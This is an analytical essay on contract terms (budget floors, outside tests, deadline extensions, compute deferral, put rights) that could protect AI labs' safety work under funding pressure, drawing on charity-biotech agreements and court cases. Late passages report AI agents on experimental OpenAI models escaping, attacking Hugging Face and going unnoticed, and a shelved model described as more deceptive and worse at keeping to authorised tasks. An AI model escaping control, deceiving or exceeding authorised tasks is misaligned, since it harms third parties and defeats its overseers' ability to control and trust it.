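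One advantage of completed outside tests is that someone other than the lab can confirm they took place. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements cover the scope of the work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. A less willing lab could weaken a test through any of these. It could choose questions it expects its model to pass, hold back a bad report until after the release, hire a tester who depends on repeat business, or submit a more cautious version of the model than the one it sells.

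Counting finished tests also creates Holmström and Milgrom's problem within the safety team. If investors release money when the lab completes ten tests, managers have a reason to move safety researchers from slow, uncertain work to quick tests that count. The lab could then meet its safety target every year even as its long-term safety research ended.

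## Contract terms that could protect safety spending and safety time

A lab can write its safety promises into its financing contracts as covenants, which are binding promises with consequences for breaking them. Some covenants protect the safety budget, and others give the lab time to finish its safety work. For a lab without revenue, time is more expensive. The illustrative lab spends $18m a month on safety, while a three-month safety delay costs its owners $940m.

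The largest AI deals have no published safety conditions, so the closest precedents come from medical charities, which make drug companies promise things that ordinary investors would not ask for.

### What medical charities ask of drug companies

The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation buys shares in biotechnology companies to obtain drugs and vaccines for poor countries. In its agreement with the foundation, Vir Biotechnology (2016) accepted $20m and promised to spend it only on a vaccine technology and on products for diseases that matter to the foundation. At least half had to go to programmes against HIV and tuberculosis. The company also promised to publish its results and to sell the products in developing countries for no more than cost plus an agreed margin.

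If the company seriously broke these promises and did not fix the breach in time, the foundation could make it buy back all the foundation's shares or find another buyer for them. The agreement calls this put right a "withdrawal right". The promises about access would still apply after the foundation left, and any buyer of the company would have to take them on.

Immunocore's *Amended & Restated Global Access Commitments Agreement* (2020) covers a similar investment of up to $40m in a British company, and it deals with danger more directly. Immunocore's drugs are potent enough to cause serious harm. The company may therefore suspend work on a drug that has not completed Phase I if it decides, in good faith and after consulting the foundation, that giving the drug to people would be too risky. Such a decision does not entitle the foundation to use its withdrawal right.

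The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation protects itself against companies that stop developing a drug it has paid for. Under the *Research, Development and Commercialization Agreement* (2012) between its non-profit affiliate and Proteostasis Therapeutics, an "interruption" occurs if 180 days in a row pass without anyone making reasonable efforts to develop a drug. The charity can then give notice, and the company has 60 days to refute the claim or offer an acceptable plan to resume. If it does neither, the charity receives an exclusive licence to finish the drug. Milken Institute's *Foundation Agreement with Biotechnology/Pharmaceutical Company* (2020), a model contract mainly for awards of up to $5m, includes a similar licence and lets the charity ask for repayment instead.

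These charities want the products that the companies promise to develop. The Gates Foundation also has a legal reason to insist on them, because it invested under a US tax rule for investments that further a charity's purposes. By contrast, most investors in an AI lab want a financial return, and some would be glad if safety researchers moved to training. The illustrative lab's $9bn round is also 225 times the $40m in Immunocore's agreement.

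Even a committed funder with a detailed contract may be disappointed. ImpactAlpha titled its article on the Gates Foundation's agreements *Linchpin of Gates Foundation’s health strategies, ‘global access agreements’ fail their COVID-19 test*.

### A safety budget in its own account

A budget floor would require the lab to spend at least a stated amount on safety. At closing, part of the investors' money would go into a separate account that the lab could use only for safety. The illustrative lab would need $324m, about 8% of its first $4.0bn, to cover the 18 months before its second tranche.

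The floor needs to be in computing hours as well as dollars. If the lab rents chips at $3 an hour, its $12m a month for safety computing buys four million hours. If managers then charge the safety team $6 an hour for the same chips, the team's budget is still $12m but buys half as much computing. A promise of four million hours a month prevents this, provided the chips are as fast as those the training teams use. The lab still needs the dollar figure to protect salaries and outside testers' fees. If the lab expects to grow, it could promise four million hours a month or 8% of its total computing, whichever is higher.

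With a floor in place, shareholders can no longer gain the $60m that might come from moving the safety team's chips to training.

Vir Biotechnology had to send the foundation a certificate each year, signed by an officer or director, describing how it had used the money. The foundation could also inspect the accounts once a year, or more often if it had good reason to suspect a breach. But Vir could count reasonable overheads towards its promised spending, and Immunocore did not have to keep the foundation's money separate from its own. When all the money is in one account, an auditor has to work out which dollars paid for which experiments. A separate account shows every withdrawal, although the lab can still relabel other research as safety work and pay for it from that account.

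Investors would probably ask for regular reports and for the return of any money left over, which the Milken Institute model contract also requires. Having to return leftover money could lead managers to rush through poor experiments in the final months. Letting unspent money carry over to the next stage would be better.

### A director who can refuse cuts

With a budget floor, managers could still spend the whole amount on quick tests and end long-term research. To prevent this, the lab could promise not to cut safety staff, safety computing or any named research programme without written consent from one independent director. That director would own no shares in the lab and have no job with its investors or suppliers.

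Charities hold similar powers themselves. Proteostasis Therapeutics could change its research budget only if the charity agreed in writing. Vir Biotechnology needed the foundation's approval before it used the foundation's money to pay dividends or buy back shares. A charity is suited to hold this veto because it wants the research to continue. An AI lab's investors might favour cutting safety spending, so the lab would have to give the veto to someone else.

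Managers can weaken a safety team without making a formal cut. OpenAI's managers reportedly did this by refusing the Superalignment team's requests for chips. A promise like Immunocore's would be harder to evade. It promised to give the foundation's projects the same effort, resources and speed as its own comparable work on infectious diseases. An AI lab could promise that its safety teams would wait no longer for chips than its training teams. The director could check this in the records of the system that assigns chips.

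The director also has a duty to the company, and might approve a cut if managers warned that the lab would otherwise close. Much depends on who appoints the director. In a scientific dispute, Proteostasis Therapeutics and the charity would each name one outside expert, and those two would choose a third. A lab's founders and investors could choose the director in the same way.

This term costs investors almost nothing. In return, they would probably ask for a say in appointing the director and a deadline, such as ten days, after which a decision could go ahead without the director's answer.

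### Outside tests before a milestone counts

Under a testing term, a milestone would count only after an outside evaluator had completed an agreed set of tests on the same version of the model, so the lab could no longer get the money sooner by skipping the tests.

Immunocore agreed to something close to this. The last $15m of its $40m depended on a "Safety Milestone", which required both the company and the foundation to decide that the HIV programme was acceptably safe and that they wanted to continue. The foundation could therefore avoid paying by deciding not to continue. A lab that is counting on $5bn needs an evaluator with no stake in the result. Investors may accept one, because the NVCA's model contract already includes outside certification as an option.

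The contract also has to specify whether the lab must pass the tests or only complete them. If completing them is enough, the lab could collect $5bn even if the evaluator found serious dangers. If the lab has to pass, managers have a stronger reason to hide problems, and the evaluator comes under pressure from both sides. One compromise would be to release the money once the evaluator has finished the tests and accepted the lab's written plan for dealing with each serious finding.

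A testing term can make safety work more expensive if it doesn't also extend the deadline. Suppose the illustrative lab finishes its model in month 17 and the tests take two months. It would have met an ordinary milestone a month early, but under the testing term it misses by a month and its owners lose $2bn. Managers who expect this will press the evaluator to hurry, much as the FDA's reviewers hurried to meet deadlines.

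A dispute over the result would also take time. In the Milken Institute model contract, two people from each side decide whether the company has reached a milestone, so they can split evenly. The two sides then have 30 days to talk before either can start arbitration, and the arbitrator may take another 30 days after the final hearing. If the process took three months, the illustrative lab would spend $540m while it waited. The contract should therefore pause the milestone deadline during the tests and any dispute.

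Investors have their own reason to accept outside tests, because they would also learn whether the model works. They would want to help choose the evaluator, see the full report, and have a deadline after which they could refuse to pay.

### Extra days for safety work

An extension clause would move the milestone back one day for each day of documented safety delay, up to a cap. If the cap is at least three months, the illustrative lab's delay would no longer reduce its 80% chance of meeting the milestone. That would remove the $400m expected loss and leave a cost of $540m.

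The lab and its investors would have to agree on what counts as a safety delay. When Immunocore suspends a drug, it must send the foundation a report explaining why and what data would lead it to reverse the decision. An AI lab could send its investors a similar report when a delay begins, and the outside evaluator could confirm that the danger was serious enough to justify the delay.

Some funding contracts give a company limited extra time. Vir Biotechnology (2022) received about $40m more from the Gates Foundation for antibody research. If the two sides moved some of this money to a new project and it ran late, the company had to keep working for a reasonable period while the money lasted, up to a fixed limit. The Milken Institute model contract lets a charity end the agreement if a company misses a milestone by more than 90 days and does not fix this within another 30 days. Kapen warns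 that a milestone with no allowance for delays can leave an otherwise healthy company without cash.

Investors would also worry about giving the training teams three more months. If the extra time raised the chance of meeting the milestone from 80% to 85%, the owners would gain $100m by declaring an unnecessary safety delay. Investors could reasonably ask the lab to stop all other work on the milestone during the extension. They might also charge for keeping the second tranche available. A fee of 1% a year on $5bn would come to $12.5m for three months, much less than the $400m the lab's owners would save.

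The cap protects investors from an endless delay, but the lab comes under pressure again when the extra time runs out. Suppose the illustrative lab needs four extra months, the cap is three, and its burn comes to $720m. If the uncovered month lowers its chance of meeting the milestone to 75%, that adds an expected loss of $100m, for a total of $820m.

The lab also has to pay its bills during the extension, which would leave it with only $220m in month 21. An investor who did not want to pay the second tranche could start a dispute and wait for the lab to run out of money.

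### Handing chips back during a pause

Most of the lab's spending during a delay goes on computing. A deferral term in its contract with the supplier would let it hand back chips until the delay ends, stop paying for them, and get the same amount of computing later. The illustrative lab would keep the $12m a month of computing that its safety teams use and hand back the rest, saving $138m a month, or $414m over three months.

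The lab needs to postpone both the chips and the payments. If the supplier only lets the lab pay later, as Broadcom lets Anthropic do, the lab will still owe $414m plus any interest for chips it did not use. A right to cancel like Reflection's would take effect too late, and would leave the lab with no claim to the chips when it wanted to resume.

The contract could instead let the lab rent out its unused chips. If the lab recovered 70% of what it paid for them, it would get back about $290m. But the most likely customer is another AI lab, which could use the chips to train its own model while the cautious lab waited.

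A supplier's attitude should depend on how easily it can find another customer. The supplier in the earlier example would lose almost nothing if it could rent the chips to someone else at the same price, but if they stood idle, it would lose far more profit than it recovered through its shares in the lab.

While chips are scarce, suppliers might grant a deferral right in return for a modest fee and a limit of, say, one pause a year. They would resist if chips were plentiful, and the lab would also get a poor price for reselling them. Chips are most likely to be plentiful after AI investment has fallen, when a lab without revenue is also short of money, so the lab should negotiate the right early. It should also refuse a long notice period, because it cannot predict when it will find a dangerous fault.

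The $414m is the most that deferral can save. If the safety teams needed twice their usual computing to investigate a problem, the saving would fall to $378m. By handing back the chips, the lab also gives up other uses for them. If half of its spending during the delay would have gone to useful work on the next model, keeping the chips would have cost a net $270m, and handing them back would save only $144m.

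### Cash for the pause

At closing, a lab could also set aside money that it may spend only during a documented safety delay. This pause reserve would let the lab survive the delay without asking anyone for money, though it would not make the delay cheaper.

The illustrative lab would need $540m to cover three months at its normal rate of spending. Setting that money aside would shorten the runway for ordinary work from 22.2 months to 19.2. If the lab could hand back its chips, it would need only $126m for the same three months, or about three weeks of normal spending.

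The rule for unused money affects how willing managers are to pause. If they can spend the reserve on training after they meet the milestone, a pause still leaves them less money for training. If unused money returns to the investors, a pause takes no money from the managers' other budgets, but they might declare one too readily to keep the reserve. The evaluator would therefore have to confirm the danger before the managers could draw on it.

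The nearest precedent is a clause that protects ordinary running costs. *SV Investment Partners, LLC, et al. v. Thoughtworks, Inc* (Laster, 2010) is a Delaware court decision on a dispute over that clause between the software consultancy ThoughtWorks and its investors. The investors had a right to sell their shares back to the company, but the board could first set aside the cash that the business needed for that year. In 2006, a court had ruled that the board could do so only for the first year in which the investors could use this right. An AI lab's contract would have to state that its reserve lasts until the milestone and that no shareholder can claim it before then.

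Investors dislike leaving money idle, so they might offer a promise to pay during a pause instead of cash at closing. That promise is another tranche, which the lab would have to collect just after telling its investors that its model might be dangerous.

### What the $940m delay costs under each term

The table applies the terms to both parts of the cost of the illustrative lab's three-month delay.

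| Terms in the contracts | Burn | Expected loss from a miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $540m | $400m | $940m |
| Budget floor | $540m | $400m | $940m |
| Deadline extension | $540m | $0 | $540m |
| Computing deferral | $126m | $400m | $526m |
| Deadline extension, and resale of chips at 70% | $250m | $0 | $250m |
| Deadline extension and computing deferral | $126m | $0 | $126m |

The budget floor leaves the total unchanged because it affects neither the burn nor the expected loss. The lab still burns $540m, with $54m coming from the safety account and $486m from its main account. Its chance of meeting the milestone still falls by 20 percentage points, so the expected loss is still $400m. A lab could keep its promise to the safety team in full and still have the same reason to release the model before the team had finished.

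Together, the extension and the deferral cut the cost by 87%, to $126m, of which $90m is for staff and other costs and $36m is for safety computing. In the earlier example of a $10bn accident, the safety work would now be worth its cost to the owners if it cut the chance of the accident by about 1.3 percentage points, instead of 9.4.

The two terms also reinforce each other. A lab that has handed back its training chips cannot use the extra three months to improve its chance of meeting the milestone, so investors have less reason to suspect it of inventing a safety concern to gain time. The lab would also reach month 21 with $634m, enough for three and a half months of normal spending, instead of $220m. With that much cash, an investor would find it much harder to force new terms on the lab by delaying the second payment.

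None of these terms protects the lab from its competitors, so any value it loses to them during the delay must be added to these totals.

### Why a put right can fail when a lab has no cash

A put right would let an investor make the lab buy back the investor's shares if the lab broke its safety promises, for example by spending its safety account on training. The right is meant to deter the lab from doing so. Companies funded by the Gates Foundation have to take the possibility of a forced buyback seriously. CureVac (2023), a vaccine developer, listed the foundation's use of its withdrawal rights among the future events covered by a warning to investors.

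To buy back the foundation's stake after a breach, Vir Biotechnology would have had to pay the original price plus 5% compound interest a year, or the market value if that was higher. The foundation would also have received a further payment if the company soon agreed to a sale, or filed for a stock market listing, at more than twice the value used for the buyback. These terms prevented the company from using a breach to buy out the foundation cheaply before a profitable deal.

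Suppose one investor provided $500m of the illustrative lab's first tranche and uses a right like this in month 18. The lab owes at least $538m and has $760m in the bank. Paying would leave it $222m, enough to cover about five weeks of spending. The penalty for neglecting safety would then take money that pays the lab's safety staff, and it would give managers a strong reason to release their model early. If every investor in the first tranche had the same right and used it, the lab would owe about $4.3bn.

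In practice, the lab might not be allowed to pay. In 2000, ThoughtWorks received $26.6m from investment funds and promised to buy back their shares after five years if it had not listed on the stock market. The technology boom ended, the company did not list, and the investors asked for their money. The company needed about $43m, but when its bank approached 45 possible lenders in 2005, the largest loan on offer was $20m. By 2010 the investors claimed $66.9m. Over sixteen quarters, the company had set aside only $4.1m for buying back shares.

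The investors argued that the company was worth enough to pay them, and their expert put its surplus of assets over liabilities and capital at $68m to $137m. Laster ruled against them because a company can have a surplus and still lack cash, and it may not buy back shares if the payment would make it insolvent. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the result in 2011 on the narrower ground that the investors had not proved the company had the funds, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc* (2012).

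An AI lab valued at $20bn with $760m in the bank could be in the same position and, unlike ThoughtWorks, it would have no paying customers. Its own board would also decide how much it could afford. Richards, Layton & Finger explain that the investors in the ThoughtWorks case could overturn such a decision only by showing bad faith, unreliable methods or a figure so wrong that it amounted to fraud. The directors who had let the lab break its safety promise would therefore have wide discretion over the penalty.

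An investor's threat to leave is more believable soon after a funding round, when the lab has plenty of cash. But other investors may then be eager to buy the lab's shares. If the investor sells to one of them, as the Gates Foundation's agreements allow, the lab loses no money and gains a shareholder who may care less about safety. An investor whose shares have risen in value may also not want to leave.

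A fall in the lab's value creates the opposite problem. If the $500m stake is now worth $250m, a put right at the original price plus interest would pay the investor more than twice what the stake is worth. The investor then has a reason to look for a safety breach, however small, to recover its money. Employees who know this may hesitate to report a problem in writing, because their report could close the lab.

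A lab could limit the damage by agreeing to buy back shares only with cash it does not need for its safety account or pause reserve, and only after the outside evaluator has confirmed a serious breach. Other investors would probably still object, or ask for the same right, because each buyback would leave less for them.

### A penalty that needs no cash

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's remedy suits a poor company better because the company hands over the research instead of money. An AI lab could agree that if it stopped a promised safety programme, a named non-profit would receive a licence to continue the work with the lab's methods, data and results. Investors might accept this more easily than a put right, especially if the non-profit could not use the research commercially.

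An AI lab's contract would need shorter time limits than a drug company's. Under the agreement with Proteostasis Therapeutics, the charity has to wait at least 240 days from the start of an interruption if the company uses its full time to reply, and up to 60 more days for the data. With the same limits, the illustrative lab could close before anyone had the right to take over its safety research if investors did not pay the second tranche. The agreement is also meant to keep the licence in force if the company goes bankrupt, and an AI lab's contract should do the same.

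A licence to the research may also be of little use without the model, so the non-profit would need supervised access to the model, with limits on how it could use it. After Immunocore suspends a drug for safety reasons, anyone with a licence from the foundation may use the drug only in work that does not involve people. An AI lab could likewise let the non-profit study a withheld model, but not release it or train it further.

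### Which terms to ask for first

Nobody has tested these seven terms at an AI lab. The author inferred the ranking below, with 1 as the highest, from the worked example and the charities' contracts. It assumes that the lab receives its money in tranches and negotiates while investors are keen to invest.

| Term | Protection | Likelihood of acceptance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline extension | 1 | 2 | Removes $400m, and the cap limits the investors' wait |
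| Computing deferral or resale | 2 | 5 | Removes up to $414m, but the supplier has to agree |
| Outside tests | 3 | 3 | Managers cannot collect the tranche without testing |
| Pause reserve | 4 | 7 | Keeps the lab alive, but leaves up to $540m idle |
| Budget floor | 5 | 4 | Protects staff and chips, but does not make waiting cheaper |
| Independent director's consent | 6 | 1 | Costs investors little, but managers can get round it |
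| Put right | 7 | 6 | Weakest or most harmful when cash is short |

In the worked example, deferral removes slightly more than the extension does. It ranks second for protection because the saving depends on the chip market and the lab may have better uses for the chips during the delay. The pause reserve would be easier to obtain if the lab already had a deferral right, because the lab would then need to set aside only $126m.

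Other labs would need to rank these terms differently. If a lab has received all its money at once, it has no funding milestone to extend, and the right to hand back chips matters most. If it rents chips by the month and can stop at any time, it already has most of what a deferral right would give it. A lab whose main safety work is long-term research is at greater risk from a quiet budget cut than from a deadline, so it should put the budget floor and the director's consent first.

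If investors will agree to only two terms, the illustrative lab should ask for outside tests and a deadline extension. Without the extension, its owners could lose $2bn if the evaluator finished a month late. The lab also needs the tests, because its managers could otherwise declare a safety delay and use the extra time for training.

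## Who can enforce a safety promise when money runs short

Outside tests and deadline extensions help only while somebody makes the lab and its investors comply with them. The lab owes a covenant only to the other parties to the contract, and those parties can waive it. In a financing contract, they are the investors.

Suppose the illustrative lab promised a budget floor and, after a three-month safety delay, has five weeks of cash left. A new investor offers $5bn on condition that the lab drops the floor, which would reserve $500m of that money for safety. The $5bn would last nearly 28 months. The existing investors would probably lose their whole investment if they refused, but would keep a share of a running lab if they agreed. Accepting would also let the managers keep their jobs, and even the safety researchers may prefer a smaller team to none.

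### How a covenant disappears

The simplest way to remove a safety promise is a waiver. Venture contracts commonly let the company and the holders of a stated majority of the preferred shares waive a term for everyone who signed. An investor with a small stake who insisted on a safety covenant can therefore be outvoted and lose that protection. No court has to approve the waiver, and outsiders may never hear of it if the company is private.

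A new funding round is an easy time to renegotiate a safety promise, because the company and its investors usually replace their old contracts then. Small biotechnology companies renegotiated their alliances when the market recovered and they could raise money elsewhere, whereas a lab with five weeks of cash would be renegotiating because it couldn't raise money elsewhere.

A company can also leave a promise in place and remove whatever made it valuable. US law protects a bondholder's right to payment from changes made without that holder's consent. A district court had ruled that the law also forbade amendments that in practice left the bondholder unpaid, but a federal appeals court overturned the decision, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Second Circuit Vacates Marblegate and Removes Uncertainty Surrounding Out-of-Court Restructurings* (2017). A bondholder who objects to a restructuring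 can therefore end up with a valid claim on a company that has little left. A lab could similarly move its models and researchers to a new company that never signed the covenant. The Gates Foundation's agreement with Vir Biotechnology guards against one version of this by requiring any buyer of Vir to take on Vir's promises.

A safety covenant protects people who have not signed it, and under American contract law they can generally enforce it only if the parties meant to give them that right. Commercial contracts often contain a clause denying it. Even when these outsiders have the right, the parties can usually change the contract until one of them has relied on the promise.

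### Who could object

| Possible enforcer | Power to act | Information | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors who signed | Can sue or withhold a tranche, but can also waive the promise | Regular reports, often a board seat | Financial, and a safety cut may raise the value of their shares |
| Independent director | Can refuse consent where the contract requires it | Board papers | Reputation and duty to the company |
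| Trust or foundation with special shares | Can often appoint and remove directors | Depends on its agreement with the lab | Its stated purpose |
| State attorney general | Can supervise charities and sue companies that break state law | Needs notice, a complaint or a subpoena | Public duty, alongside many other cases |
| Outside beneficiaries | Usually none under the contract | Mostly news reports | They would suffer the harm |

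Employees often learn of a broken promise before anyone listed in the table does. They can report it, but they are not parties to the financing contract either.

Investors may have trouble proving that a breach cost them anything. Courts normally award enough money to put a plaintiff in the financial position they would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. If the illustrative lab moved its safety computing to training and became more valuable, an investor who sued would have no loss to claim. The investor could instead ask a court to make the lab restore the budget, but would have reason to do so only if they wanted the safety work more than the extra training.

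An independent director owes duties to the company, and shareholders could accuse a director of ruining it by blocking the only available funding. Some labs have tried to widen these duties by becoming public benefit corporations, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over a neglected public purpose. At an unlisted company, those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares, which is a $400m stake in a lab worth $20bn.

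### The effort Johnson & Johnson promised

Two disputes over acquisitions show what courts do when somebody has both the right and a reason to sue. In April 2019, Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a start-up that made surgical robots. It paid $3.4bn at once and promised up to $2.35bn more if the products reached ten milestones, according to Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*. The products reached none, and Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of Auris's former shareholders.

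Johnson & Johnson had promised the same effort it usually gave its "priority medical device products". It could adjust that effort for ten listed reasons, including safety risks, trouble with regulators and expected profit. But it could not act in order to avoid the payments, or count them as a cost when making business decisions.

After the purchase, the buyer put Auris's main robot into a winner-take-all contest with its own robot. It then combined the two teams, dropped the approval strategy the milestones depended on, and stopped rewarding employees for reaching them. Many Auris staff left.

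Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled in September 2024 that Johnson & Johnson had broken its promise, and awarded over $1bn. The company argued on appeal that the ten reasons let it follow its own business judgement. The state's Supreme Court disagreed in January 2026, ruling that Johnson & Johnson could choose among reasonable ways of reaching the milestones, but could not take steps that predictably undermined them in favour of other business aims.

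The ruling suggests that covenants are easier to enforce when they give a judge something to compare. The Chancery judge could look at how Johnson & Johnson had treated Velys, another of its priority devices. If a lab promises that its safety teams will wait no longer for chips than its training teams, a judge can compare the two waiting times. A promise of "appropriate" safety work would be much harder to enforce.

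Johnson & Johnson won on one point. The contract tied the milestones to a quick approval route, which the FDA later closed for the main robot's first use. The Chancery judge had held that an implied duty of good faith required the company to take the slower route. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the parties could have foreseen the change. Courts use the implied duty only to fill gaps that nobody could have anticipated, not to add protections the parties could easily have written themselves.

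That milestone accounted for $300m of the original award, according to *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* by Weinstein, Richter and Epstein. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that won the case, reported a final judgment of about $811m. An AI lab's covenant could have a similar gap if it named particular tests and a new kind of model made them useless, so the covenant should also state who chooses replacement tests.

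The courts also found fraud. During the negotiations, Johnson & Johnson's chief executive told Auris that one milestone was "highly certain". That milestone depended on the approval of a Johnson & Johnson catheter, and ten days earlier the company's deal team had learned that the FDA was investigating a patient's death in the catheter's trial. Founders who assured investors that a safety team was getting its promised chips, knowing that it wasn't, might face a similar claim even without a safety covenant. The investors would still have to show that they lost money because they believed the founders.

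### An approval five weeks late

When Bristol Myers Squibb bought the drug company Celgene in 2019, it gave Celgene's shareholders the right to an extra $9 per share if the FDA approved three drugs by set dates. According to the federal appeals court decision in *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (Second Circuit, 2026), the company would owe more than $6bn if all three approvals were on time and nothing if any was late. Bristol Myers Squibb promised to use "Diligent Efforts" to get the approvals.

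The first approval came in time. The second, for a lymphoma cell therapy, was due by 31 December 2020 but came about five weeks late, in February 2021. The rights had lapsed, and their holders received nothing.

UMB Bank, acting as trustee for the holders, sued in June 2021, alleging that Bristol Myers had not made the promised efforts. Much of the case has concerned whether UMB was really the trustee. The holders had appointed it shortly before the deadline, after one of the largest holders publicly linked the original trustee to Bristol Myers. Under the contract, only registered holders could replace a trustee. A single nominee was the registered holder of nearly all the rights, but the investors who owned them had signed the appointment themselves.

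Bristol Myers accepted the new trustee when it was appointed but challenged the appointment almost two and a half years into the lawsuit. A judge dismissed the case on that ground in September 2024. The appeals court revived the case on 13 August 2026 and sent it back to the lower court.

UMB had meanwhile filed a second suit, and in December 2025 the same judge let it proceed on a claim that Bristol Myers acted in bad faith when it took the payment rights off the stock exchange, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit* (2025). In May 2026 the judge ruled that an individual holder had no right to enforce the contract, as Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Shuts Down Lawsuit Over Celgene Investor Rights* (2026) reports. Bristol Myers has settled another suit by Celgene investors for $239m. But when the appeals court ruled in August, more than five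 and a half years after the deadline, no court had decided whether the company made diligent efforts.

A deadline extension like the one proposed for the illustrative lab might have saved the holders' money. Without an extension, the party that owes a payment can gain billions from a short delay.

### Why these plaintiffs could afford to sue

In both disputes, the people who lost money had enough at stake to pay for years of litigation. UMB Bank's *Holders of Contingent Value Rights* names four law firms that the trustee has hired. People whom an unsafe AI model might harm have no fixed payment to claim, and nobody can identify them before an accident. A non-profit that signed a safety covenant could sue over it but might win no money, so the contract would have to cover its legal costs.

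Nearly seven years passed between the Auris purchase and the final judgment, and Johnson & Johnson could still pay. Unless it raised more money, the illustrative lab would close long before a case like that ended, and a judgment against it would then be worth as little as a put right. An urgent court order to stop managers from emptying the safety account would be more useful, but the enforcer would have to learn of the plan before the money was gone.

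### OpenAI's undertakings to Delaware and California

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could speak for people outside the deal. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state.

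The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained several safety promises from OpenAI in return for not objecting to its restructuring. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair is not a company director but may attend all board meetings.

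OpenAI's investors cannot waive these promises. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that a San Francisco court would settle disputes and that the agreement would end only if both sides consented in writing. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. OpenAI must also pay for experts the office hires to review certain major changes.

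The memorandum has gaps. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or to weaken its special shares, but the state has no automatic veto. The foundation controls the company only while it holds those shares, and the foundation's board decides whether to give them up. The memorandum also sets no minimum for safety staff, computing or spending.

Critics doubt that the foundation is independent enough to use its powers. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement. One critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. It received about 26%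 of the company, a stake worth $130bn, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). At that valuation, a safety delay that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost the foundation $1.3bn.

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Delaware later served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California sued OpenAI and its foundation in November (ABC News, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*).

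The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it did not learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face reported the attack. If that is right, the safety committee could not have used its powers in time.

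California brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies that have signed no undertakings. The state could sue a lab without revenue after a similar incident, but it would have much less influence over the lab's financing beforehand. The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because it had begun as a non-profit and needed their approval to reorganise. A lab that starts as an ordinary company doesn't need that approval. Its founders could recreate part of this arrangement by giving a non-profit special shares at the outset, while investors are still competing to get in.

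### The votes that can change Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board and, unlike OpenAI's foundation, would lose nothing if a safety delay lowered the company's value. But a large enough majority of shareholder votes can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls this a "failsafe" that protects shareholders, and says the required majority rises over time. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts it at 75% of the votes before November 2025, excluding some classes of shares, and describes such a vote as one of two possible routes to a change.

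Those who can enforce the trust agreement also have a stake in the company's financing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes an account that gives the right to enforce it to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders that have held enough shares for long enough, and that does not list members of the public.

A 75% threshold is hard to reach when shareholders disagree, but they are least likely to disagree when the company cannot pay next month's bills. If a new investor would rescue the illustrative lab only if the change were made, its managers might collect the votes in a few days. Anthropic, with its large revenues, has not been in this position.

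### Anthropic's pause commitments

A lab can withdraw a promise even more easily when the promise appears only in its own policy. Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell too far behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did, but the company dropped its unilateral commitments in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

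In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, they also objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. By the organisers' count, the statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week.

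Anthropic's argument has some force, since a pause by one lab does not stop the others. But the same was true when Anthropic first made the promise, and a pause does prevent harm from that lab's own models. Anthropic was not short of money, whereas a lab about to run out could make the same argument and add that a pause would put it out of business. If its founders want the promise to hold in that situation, they have to let somebody else decide when an exception applies.

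### A model OpenAI could afford to hold back

A lab can sometimes hold back a model without an outside enforcer, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

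OpenAI gave up a release it had planned to sell, which is better evidence of restraint than a written policy. But it could afford to do so more easily than most labs because it still had other models on sale, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The attack on Hugging Face two months earlier had also given it reason to be careful.

The illustrative lab has no other product. If it shelved the model meant to meet its milestone, its chance of receiving the $5bn on time could fall from 80% to almost nothing. If missing the milestone costs the owners $2bn, as assumed earlier, the expected loss would be $1.6bn, plus $180m for each month of further work. The managers might still wait, but they would be risking the company.

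### Giving an outsider the right to refuse

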